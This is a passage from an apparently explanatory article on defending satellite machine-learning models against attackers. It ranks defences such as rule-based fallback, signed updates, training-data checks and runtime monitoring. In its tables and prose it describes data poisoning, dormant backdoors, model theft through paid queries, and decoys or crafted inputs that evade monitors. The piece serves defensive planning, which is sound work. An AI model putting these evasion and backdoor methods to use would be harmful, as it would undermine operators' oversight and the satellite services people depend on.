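| A sudden, visible failure | Overloading the model, though jamming is usually easier | Hacktivists, terrorists, states at war |
| A payment from the owner | Theft of the model and a threat to publish it | Organised criminals |

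An operator can use this table without knowing who is likely to attack. An operator whose model detects warships should expect someone to want to hide one, and should test whether patterns and decoys can do so. For a model that counts cars outside supermarkets, theft by a competitor is a more realistic concern.

### What to protect first

Most operators should secure their ground systems and command links before they buy any special protection for models, because an intruder who controls either has little need to fool a model. Better passwords, encryption and software updates also stop attackers who have no interest in machine learning.

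*Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CubeSat Missions* (Shelby, 2026) supports this order for small satellites. Shelby collected 42 weaknesses and rated their severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.2 for ground systems, 8.0 for communications and 6.9 for onboard computers. These ratings don't measure how often attackers use each weakness, but their order agrees with the segment weights of Shigol and colleagues.

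The operator then has to decide which models matter. The Aerospace Corporation recommends identifying the functions whose loss would do the most harm and giving those the strongest protection. By that standard, a model that can fire thrusters should be protected before one that sorts pictures, unless someone uses the pictures to detect missiles.

Four defences then cover most of the attacks on the model itself.

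| Defence | Attackers it could stop or slow | Attackers it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checked training data | Hobbyists and activists who add false examples to public data; competitors; careless or malicious labellers | A state or insider that controls both the data and the checks |
| Signed updates | Criminals and other intruders who try to swap a model file; insiders without the signing key | A supplier or state that alters the model before approval |
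| Runtime monitoring | Outsiders who need many attempts; intruders who cause obvious errors | A state with a well-tested disguise or a backdoor that is still waiting for its trigger |
| Rule-based fallback | Terrorists and hacktivists who want an outage; criminals who disable a model for ransom | Thieves who copy a model; anyone who causes errors that nobody notices |

Falling back on simple rules should usually come first among these defences, because it helps even if nobody attacks, for example when radiation damages a model. Shigol and colleagues recommend it for routing, beam allocation and power management. A beam scheduler could give every area an equal share of capacity until engineers repaired the model. The fallback reduces the loss from an attack without the operator having to guess who is responsible. It has to provide acceptable service, though, since an attacker may trigger it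 to make the satellite more predictable.

Signed updates are also worth adding early. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) recommends pairing signatures with version numbers, tests before release, gradual rollout and a way to restore an earlier model. Gradual rollout is especially useful for a constellation. If an operator sends a new model to two satellites and waits a week, an intruder who has tampered with the model may spoil the work of two satellites instead of two hundred. A patient state could defeat this with a backdoor that stays inactive for the first week.

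Checking training data deserves more money if the operator often retrains its models or uses data from unfamiliar sources. Shigol and colleagues suggest confirming where data came from, filtering out unusual examples and checking the rest before each round of training. Their results support this advice, since poisoning was among the main threats in all five cases. An operator that trained its model once on its own archive, and doesn't plan to retrain it, has less to gain from these checks.

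Runtime monitoring checks for odd inputs and outputs while the model is working. Comparing a satellite's answer with one calculated on the ground could expose an altered onboard model. It would be less useful against a painted decoy, which might fool both models. Shelby considers small anomaly detectors the most practical of the new security technologies for CubeSats because they can run on milliwatts. But realistic telemetry for training these detectors is scarce, and an attacker can design inputs to evade them too.

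The monitor's response should not endanger the satellite. The Aerospace Corporation advises connecting onboard intrusion detection to the system that handles ordinary faults, and says any response should at least keep the spacecraft safe and operating. A monitor that shuts down the radio whenever it detects anything unusual would give a publicity seeker an easy way to cause an outage.

None of the four does much against a competitor that copies a model through paid queries, so an operator still needs to limit customers' orders. The specialists who reviewed FRAME wanted the questionnaire to cover how many queries an attack needs, because one that needs thousands is easier to detect.

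### Attackers can change their plans

A defence changes the order of the remaining risks. FRAME shows this with a model that ranks product reviews in an online shop. Adversarial retraining, which means training a model on examples designed to fool it, lowered the calculated score for the most serious evasion attack from 5.98 to 1.80. An attack that slows the model down then ranked highest, at 2.85.

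Those scores assume that attackers keep the same preferences. A vandal who finds one model well defended may pick another company, while a state that needs to hide a particular base will look for another method against the same satellite. Each new defence therefore reduces the risk from a determined attacker by less than its score suggests. An operator that expects such an attacker has more reason to combine radar with camera images.

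A university with a small satellite could reasonably stop after securing its accounts, keeping old copies of its model and preparing a simple fallback. A company that sells image analysis has more reason to pay for query limits and protected backups, because it attracts competitors who want its models as well as criminals seeking money. A military operator should assume that a state will study its model for years, and spend more on vetting suppliers, separating duties among staff and testing the model against disguises.

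Shigol and colleagues advise operators to repeat the assessment every year and after any major change to the software or the model. An operator should also repeat it when it signs a military customer or when a war starts in an area its satellites photograph, because either event could suddenly attract a new attacker.
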